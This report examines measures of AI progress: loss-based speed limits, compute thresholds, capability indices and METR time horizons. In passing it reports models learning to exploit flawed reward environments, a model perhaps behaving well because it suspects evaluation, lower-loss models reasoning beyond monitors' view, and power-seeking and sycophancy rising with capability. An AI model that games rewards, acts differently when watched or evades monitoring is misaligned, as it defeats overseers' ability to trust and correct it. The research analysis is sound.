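*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, adds that the speed-up came at different times at different companies. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat during its speed-up.

None of this proves that either measure is wrong. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares predictive accuracy to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not linearly, so a bend on one scale may disappear on another. However, a limit on how low the loss can go would correspond to different levels of capability in different years, depending on how quickly reinforcement learning is advancing.

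### A floor that stops the weaker model

The most detailed reply to Pachocki came from Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal and shares its aim, which he describes as avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI) without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

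First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's own loss figures with the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The last column uses a hypothetical floor of 0.89.

| Model | Loss | AECI | With a floor of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | allowed |
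| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | stopped |

The floor would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. Any floor between 0.876 and 0.902 would do the same. Raising it to 0.903 would stop both models, while o1 would pass by 0.001. No floor can separate GPT-4o from o1, because their losses are the same to three decimal places.

The two kinds of training differ greatly in how much the loss falls for a given gain in AECI. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 22 points.

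Anthropic's models also improved while their loss stayed the same. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a loss of 0.279. Their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

These cases show that loss can't be the only limit. But they come from the period when reinforcement learning was changing fastest, and Anthropic's 2026 figures look different.

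| Claude model | Loss on Anthropic's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and AECI put these seven models in the same order, apart from the unreleased August model, which scores slightly below Opus 5.5. The correlation is about −0.95. Some correlation is inevitable because both measures improve with time, and seven models from one company are a small sample. But the result suggests that loss tracks overall capability quite well when a company's post-training changes gradually, and fails when the company finds a new way to improve models after pretraining. A limit on loss would have to work even when companies find new post-training methods, because it would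 give them a strong reason to look for them.

### How to raise a loss without weakening a model

Kaplan's second drawback is that using loss as a limit changes what developers have reason to report. In ordinary research, developers try to make the loss as low as they can, so they have no reason to report a poor one. A floor on the loss would give them one. People often call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

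机器之心 lists several methods that Kaplan thinks could worsen the measured loss without harming the finished model:

- Developers normally make smaller and smaller updates to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. They could change this schedule and let later training make up the difference.
- They could add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another.
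- They could let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text, so that the model meets it less well prepared.

None of these requires deliberate cheating. A team choosing between two equally good recipes would only have to pick the one with the higher loss.

Suppose a model gives every correct token 5% less probability than it otherwise would, for example 0.475 instead of 0.50, and spreads the difference over unlikely alternatives. Its loss rises by −ln 0.95, or 0.051, though it would usually still rank the same token first. That increase would raise a loss of 0.68, the bottom of Pachocki's window, to 0.73, where OpenAI already is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never write the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is in other respects.

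Kaplan also points out that a worse loss does a company almost no commercial harm. Customers never use the base model, and neither do most employees. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than an odd choice of training schedule.

Critics outside the companies disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could easily raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to distort, though he accepts that sabotaging the result on one particular dataset would be trivial. Kaplan's point about customers seems to settle the choice between loss and capability indices, at least for a company that sells its best models. The point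 is weaker for models a company keeps to itself, since no customer would notice if they did badly on a test.

Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their losses. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, and Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, less than half that of OpenAI's unreleased model from November 2026. Claude 1 was obviously not the better model. The two losses are hard to compare because the companies use different code and Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into shorter tokens.

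Measuring loss in bits per byte on a shared set of text would remove most of this problem, but each company would have to let someone run that text through its base models, and publishing the text would risk it ending up in training data. Alternatively, each company could set its own floor on its own scale. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that this is good enough to begin with, because how loss changes within one model family matters most at first. However, rivals would have to take a lot on trust if a company picked its own floor on its own private code.

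### More reinforcement learning instead

The third drawback is about safety. Kaplan expects that if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would train smaller, cheaper base models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

He thinks this path may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If a rule has a flaw, the model can earn a high score by exploiting it, and more training strengthens the habit. The model may then learn to pursue high scores in general instead of doing what people wanted. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

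Kaplan also gives preliminary evidence that stronger base models behave better after post-training. Anthropic put four models through the same post-training pipeline, then used automated audits to score them for misaligned behaviour (lower is better).

| Model, from the weakest base model to the strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
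| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's caveat is serious. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in an evaluation, which may be why it behaved well. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 could then look safer than Haiku 5.5 even if they weren't.

The comparison also addresses only half of his argument. It varies the base model and keeps post-training broadly the same, whereas a limit on loss would hold the base model fixed and increase reinforcement learning. To test the claim directly, Anthropic would need to make a small base model as capable as a larger one using reinforcement learning alone, then audit both. The incidents with flawed environments are better evidence for the other half because they show how reinforcement learning goes wrong, but they don't show how much worse it would get under a limit.

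Pretraining also carries a safety risk. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower loss can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the models that companies use as monitors to improve along with the ones they watch. On balance, he thinks limiting pretraining alone is the riskier choice. Pachocki's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", could also cover limits on post-training, so Kaplan's objection applies to a cruder policy than the one Pachocki described.

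### What a limit on loss would still achieve

One practical advantage of loss is that a developer knows it before starting the reinforcement learning that might produce dangerous behaviour. The developer can measure it at the end of pretraining and estimate it well before then. Loss also keeps falling after a benchmark has stopped distinguishing between the best models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, responding to the proposal, called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit under many plans for slowing AI development.

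Pachocki claims that loss could serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has a test for. If the compression argument is right, loss on a broad sample of text doesn't depend on somebody having thought of the right questions, as every benchmark-based measure does.

The warning would be vague, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss thresholds in earlier research had the same weakness. Pachocki extrapolated his window of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent experience, and he doesn't offer a theory of why abilities should appear there. A fall in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model more widely than usual, but the results would be hard to predict from the loss.

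How much would a floor actually slow progress? Ivanov used the 19 open-weight models, all trained to reason, to estimate this. He fitted their ECI scores with

ECI = a + b·(base-model loss) + c·(release date)

after adjusting the losses for differences between tokenizers. The constant c is the number of points a year by which models improve when the loss stays the same, and so measures progress from everything except better prediction. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 6.9/13.3, or about 52%, of total progress, with a range of 35% to 75%.

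If the same held at the leading companies, a gain of 20 points would take about 2.9 years under a limit instead of 1.5. Ivanov describes halving the speed as the most a limit could achieve, and isn't sure the result transfers. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put their money and staff into other methods, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. He still thinks halving the rate would be better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount. His estimate supports Kaplan's first objection but makes it less damaging, because a measure that captures half of progress is still worth limiting if companies can keep it reliable.

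A pause at the limit would also not stop research. Stein-Perlman objects that companies would keep discovering better training methods and could make a large jump as soon as the limit lifted, or have the methods stolen by someone who ignored the limit. He would rather limit AI research and development itself, through caps on compute or delays before companies use a new model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI, which would make this concern pressing.

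### Compute thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a different proxy, training compute, and define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Regulators can estimate compute from chips and running time, without access to the model or agreement on a test. Companies also can't distort compute by changing how they measure it, as they could with loss.

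But compute is a training input, and the capability a given amount produces keeps changing. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so a developer could build an equally capable model and stay far below the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases far fewer. They include models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much worse measure of a model's ability than loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

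Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. That would bring more models under the law for a while, but the same improvements in algorithms would make the new threshold less effective too. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes a similar case for limiting loss rather than compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute alone would miss.

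Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the size of a single training run has become a poor guide. A cap on a company's total computing power could therefore slow its research even if none of its models reached a threshold set for individual models.

### Kaplan's alternative

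Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the model's overall capability after all its training, using an index such as the ECI; its ability to evade monitoring; and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work still involves people. If reinforcement learning produced another jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3, the capability index would show it even though the loss would not.

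He combines these with two measures to give the numbers practical effect. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, and could test unreleased models, where an acceleration in research would start. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Following a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, companies would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it in AI research, to give evaluators time to work.

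The additions make the limit harder to apply in time. A developer can calculate a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, but it can measure the final capability score only after the training that the limit might have prevented. An index would therefore have to be both accurate and predictable from earlier models to serve as the limit that Pachocki wanted loss to be.

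## Indices that combine many benchmarks into one number

Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss relies on an index of general capability. Such an index can stand in for a dangerous ability only if that ability rises along with the ones that benchmarks test. If all abilities rose together, a developer could estimate how much a model knows about pathogens from its maths and reading scores, and the choice of benchmarks for the index would hardly matter. Some dangerous abilities do roughly rise with the others, at least across models that differ widely in capability.

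### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test results and call the common element a general factor. Researchers often use principal component analysis to measure how strong the pattern is. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. If it accounts for most of the variation in the table, one number per model can replace most of the scores.

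Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the scores, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

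These components can also go into a scaling law. Within a model family f, they rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the forecast into two steps:

capability = θ_f·log(compute) + ν_f

σ⁻¹(error on a harder task) = β·capability + α

σ⁻¹ undoes the S-shaped function, turning a percentage into a number without upper or lower limits. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families, because some families gain more capability from the same compute, but all families share β and α. The second step can therefore use public models from many developers, including those whose training compute is secret.

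Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps, based on results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that simple benchmarks can stand in for a complex ability. But programming mattered most for these tasks, so the best predictor was a particular mix of components rather than the overall average. To find the right mix for a dangerous task, a developer would need results from models that can already do some of it.

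Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a slightly weaker general factor in 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, where the first component explained about 71% of the variation. The figure follows almost directly from how closely the benchmarks agree. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains

share = [1 + (n − 1)·r] / n

The average correlation among the 12 benchmarks was 0.675, which implies that the general factor explains 70% of the variation in scores. Under the same assumption, each benchmark has a correlation of √0.70, or 0.84, with the general factor, so the factor is a good guide to a typical benchmark but leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained.

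The wide range of models in these studies also makes the factor look stronger than it would among models of similar capability. The chat models ran from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its time. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.84 with general capability across such a range. Among models whose general capability varies only a third as much, with the same benchmark-specific scatter, the correlation would be about 0.46. A general score that separates weak models from strong ones could therefore still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at a particular task.

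### Which safety measures follow general capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks labelled as safety research measure anything besides capability. If the benchmarks don't, a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The researchers used the first component to give each model a capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the model's results on each safety benchmark. The table shows some of these correlations, with the signs arranged to match the middle column.

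| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | More hazardous knowledge | 0.88 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | More hazardous knowledge | 0.86 |
| WMDP, chemistry | More hazardous knowledge | 0.81 |
| ETHICS | Better at recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists more attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
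| MACHIAVELLI | Seeks less power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82, so hazardous knowledge correlates with general capability about as closely as scores on two exams in the same subject correlate with each other. This is the strongest evidence for using a general index as a proxy for danger.

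Part of the agreement may come from the format, though, since WMDP and many of the 12 capability benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues showed how much of a WMDP score can come from shortcuts. A developer can also make WMDP scores diverge from general capability by removing hazardous biology from the training data, as they did with their filtered models. A general index would overstate what such a model knows about biology, and understate what a model with extra biology training knows.

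A high index score is a reason to expect that a model knows dangerous things, but it is a poor guide to how the model will behave. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they sought more power in the games and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers can't reliably guess how a benchmark correlates with capability from what it is supposed to measure. For example, resistance to older attacks that add typos or reword questions rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

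### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores. In practice, evaluators stop using a benchmark once the best models saturate it, so an old model and a new one may have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem with a method that the research group Epoch AI now uses for the ECI. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

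score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A benchmark with questions of similar difficulty has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of the questions to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability.

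In an invented example, model P took only an easy exam, model R took only a hard one, and model Q took both. Both exams have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy exam | Hard exam | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62% | not taken | 0.5 |
| Q | 82% | 18% | 1.5 |
| R | not taken | 38% | 2.5 |

P's 62% corresponds to a capability of 0.5, since σ(0.5) = 0.62, and Q's 82% corresponds to 1.5. Q's 18% on the hard exam puts it 1.5 units below that exam's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. R's 38% puts it half a unit below 3, at 2.5. R is therefore 2 units ahead of P, although they never took the same exam. The formula predicts that R would score 92% on the easy exam and P would score 8% on the hard one.

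The result depends on the slopes. If the hard exam's slope were 2, its difficulty would be 2.25 and R's capability would be 2, only 1.5 units ahead of P. Q's scores alone can't show which slope is right, but adding a second model that took both exams could, because its lead over Q would have to be the same on both. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

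The full fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The units are arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability C and difficulty D changes no prediction. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in the public index and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

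Because the fit is joint, new data can change the score of a model that hasn't changed. Llama 3-70B scores 119.1 in an Epoch fit with models up to December 2025 and 122.6 in a later fit with models up to August 2026.

### Forecasting the index

The index predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. An index is therefore usually a better proxy than one benchmark picked at random.

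To turn it into a scaling law, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute F:

C = k·ln(F) + b

They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, because models in the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly 9 points on the public index, where one unit equals about 24 points.

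The constant b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and among leading models it rose by about 0.3 units a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. This estimate is very rough, with an overall range of 1 to 50, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20. A forecast based on compute therefore has to include a guess about future algorithms, which may affect the result more than the amount of compute does.

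Many forecasters extrapolate the index over time instead. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. Reasoning models had just begun to appear, and the trend changed.

### The speed-up in 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines to the record-setting models and found that the growth rate rose in April 2024, from 0.35 units of capability a year to 0.69. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the public scale and found that the rate increased from about 8 to 15 points a year. The estimate is uncertain because only 17 models set records in the four years it covered. The 90% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the change runs from March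 2023 to August 2024.

Noise can also produce a bend. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When they simulated a doubling in speed, the method usually detected it within two or three months. A detection is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that progress has sped up.

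Later data make a real speed-up more likely. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by fitting each to earlier models and using it to predict later ones. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In an update with models up to the summer of 2026, the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models gain 6.

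The bend came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. This is most likely because the two lines were forced to meet, which would make a sudden jump in September followed by faster growth look much like a bend in April. In September 2024, o1-mini scored about 4 points more than the best non-reasoning model. Lines that are 4 points apart and rise at 14 and 6 points a year would have crossed half a year earlier, in the spring of 2024.

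The index based on WeirdML V2, which showed no speed-up, included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change. But the three measures that sped up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI points out that progress may not have sped up in abilities that are harder to check. Many steps in a biological attack, such as getting a laboratory procedure to work, are hard to check with software.

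### Abilities that improve at different rates

A general factor measured at one time can't show whether abilities will keep rising together. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied this directly. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, with between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs. Instead of plotting the error on one kind of test, they plotted the ratio between the errors on two:

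G(F) = E_A(F) / E_B(F) = γ·F^Δβ

F is training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference in how fast the two errors fall. A catches up with B if Δβ is negative and falls further behind if it is positive, even though both may be improving.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects narrowed as models grew. In one series of models, a hundredfold increase in compute cut the loss on science and technology questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of the humanities loss to the science loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a Δβ of about −0.05. Small models had different strengths depending on which of three text collections they were trained on, but larger models were more even across subjects on all three. An average over exam subjects therefore loses little information at scale.

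The results differed for national varieties of English. As models grew, their gap with American English gradually narrowed on Canadian English, stayed about the same on Singaporean English and widened on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. In one collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at 10^20 FLOPs Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English and Nigerian English about 5%. Varieties with more English speakers online improved faster. By analogy, a dangerous skill that people seldom write about could fall behind the average as models grow, though these results don't test that.

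The third comparison used 154 sets of questions Anthropic developed to detect risky tendencies. Held and colleagues measured how much probability the models gave to the risky answers. The trends differed among five tendencies, which an average over all five would not have shown. Answers in favour of self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence became more likely with scale on all three collections. Answers in favour of scheming hardly changed, and those in favour of resisting correction stayed flat or became less likely, by at most 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

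These were small models without post-training, and the largest used about a millionth of the compute at which California's law begins to apply. Choosing a risky answer is also very different from being able to act on it. The result is weak evidence of how frontier models behave, but it shows that risks can move in different directions while general capability rises steadily.

### What the benchmarks leave out

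An index measures only the subjects its benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues think their index probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weight each subject gets also depends partly on how its benchmarks happen to be divided. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, its subject counts twice. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The index may therefore make these models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are.

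One number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score and still be very capable in its own field. This matters for safety because a model built for biology or hacking could stay below any threshold set on a general index.

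Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. A model with 155 points overall and 160 in cybersecurity does as well on cybersecurity tests as Epoch would expect from a model with 160 overall. The cybersecurity index also includes many tests that the general index leaves out. It is a more relevant y-axis for someone worried about cyberattacks, and the gap between a model's cybersecurity and general scores shows whether the general index is a good substitute.

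All these versions still consist of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues caution that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of the useful work AI could do. Evaluators also often run models with prompts and tools that differ from those in real products.

Two models with the same index score could therefore differ a good deal in real work, but a rule that used only the index would treat them alike. The earlier calculation also suggests that such models could differ, since general capability is a much weaker predictor among models that are close together.

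### Do the intervals mean anything?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If so, a steeper slope would mean faster progress. Critics who deny that any capability scale has meaningful intervals would reply that the size of a gap depends on a choice the scale's builders made.

In the ECI, that choice is the S-shaped function σ. We could define a different capability scale, K = e^C, and rescale each benchmark's difficulty in the same way, as B = e^D. The formula would become

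score = K^α / (K^α + B^α)

This predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one scale over the other. But progress looks very different on the two scales. Suppose models P, Q and R from the earlier example came out a year apart.

| Model | C | K = e^C | Score on the easy exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Q | 1.5 | 4.5 | 82% |
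| R | 2.5 | 12.2 | 92% |
| Progress appears to be | steady | speeding up | slowing down |

None of these columns is wrong. The critics are right that a question such as "is AI progress exponential?" has no answer until someone chooses a scale, and that the benchmarks can't determine which scale to use.

A sudden change of speed is more robust than gradual acceleration, which can appear or disappear with the choice of scale. Any smooth rescaling preserves a sudden change and the ratio of the speeds before and after it. For example, K always rises at K times the rate of C. K is almost the same just before and just after the change, so if C suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, K does too.

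This partly supports Epoch's finding. If reasoning models caused a sharp break in 2024, the break would appear on every smooth scale. But several gradual curves fitted the data nearly as well as the broken line, and those curves could become straight lines on another scale. A change in the benchmarks could also produce a false break. If new tests on which reasoning helps entered the index at about the same time as reasoning models, the index would have begun to measure a somewhat different mix of abilities.

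Rescaling an index doesn't change how it ranks models, as long as higher scores stay higher. It doesn't change forecasts either, as long as the forecaster converts the curve to the new scale. A straight line through P, Q and R in units of C predicts that next year's model will have a capability of 3.5 and score 62% on the hard exam. Converted to units of K, the line becomes a steep curve that still predicts 62%. Someone who instead continued the last step in K as a straight line would predict only 50%. Next year's result can show which forecast is more accurate without anyone having to decide which scale measures true capability.

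*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits three different functions to METR's time-horizon data and finds that an S-shaped curve fits best. That curve levels off in the near future, while METR's exponential curve keeps accelerating, so forecasts can depend heavily on the choice of curve. The paper fits and tests the curves on the same few AI models, which makes the comparison weak evidence about future progress. The record on Epoch's index, a different measure, rose from 155 in December 2025 to over 162 in June 2026, with no sign of levelling off.

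A rule that requires extra tests for any model above the current record depends only on how the index ranks models. A forecast of the index is easier to check when it is converted back into benchmark scores. Epoch AI shows the score it expects on each benchmark for any value of the index, so a forecast of 170 points can be read as a list of scores that a future model should achieve.

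## The length of task a model can finish

A capability index has no natural unit, so a score of 160 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. METR's time horizon uses hours of human work as its unit. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. Most of the tasks involve writing and running software, so they resemble what a model might do on its own more closely than exam questions do.

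### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable timings, METR relies on expert estimates or on times from its quality checks.
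2. Run the model on the same tasks. It gets tools and six independent attempts at each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. Fit a curve that predicts success from task length:

 P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

 where t is the human time, σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, and h and β are constants fitted separately for each model.
4. Read off h. When t = h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

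The constant β determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. For a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of finishing it is σ(−1.2), or 23%. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, which gives σ(1.2), or 77%.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. In the units used here, the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) becomes

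h_p = h·(1/p − 1)^(ln 2 / β)

| Required success rate | Horizon of the example model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds |

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could invalidate the result. But it may be the relevant horizon for work where a single failure is serious and nobody is checking.

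The figures also depend on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in human time. The chance of success then halves with every additional h minutes of task length. With the same 60-minute horizon, the chance of finishing a four-hour task would be 6% instead of 23%, and the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes instead of 12.

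The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long a model can work without help. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

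### A steady trend at a disputed speed

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported the original result in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They combined RE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning research tasks, with HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks, and 66 new shorter tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. If the trend continued and carried over to real software work, models would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years.

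Like METR's plot of OpenAI's loss, this trend has release date on the x-axis instead of training compute, so it can't separate the effects of compute, algorithms and post-training.

In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software to run the tests, but this accounted for little of the change in the estimates.

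| Model | Horizon on the old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The revision lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth from about 4.6 times a year to 6.9. For the period since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth from about 10 times a year to 17. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimate for the period since 2023 is within the old one's margin of error, but the change shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of tasks.

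Later measurements favour the faster rates. If the seven-month trend had continued from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the longest horizon would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026. METR's 20 November update puts it much higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

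Even people who know the measure well expected slower progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's measurement of a working week is at the top of her original range, although it used a different set of tasks.

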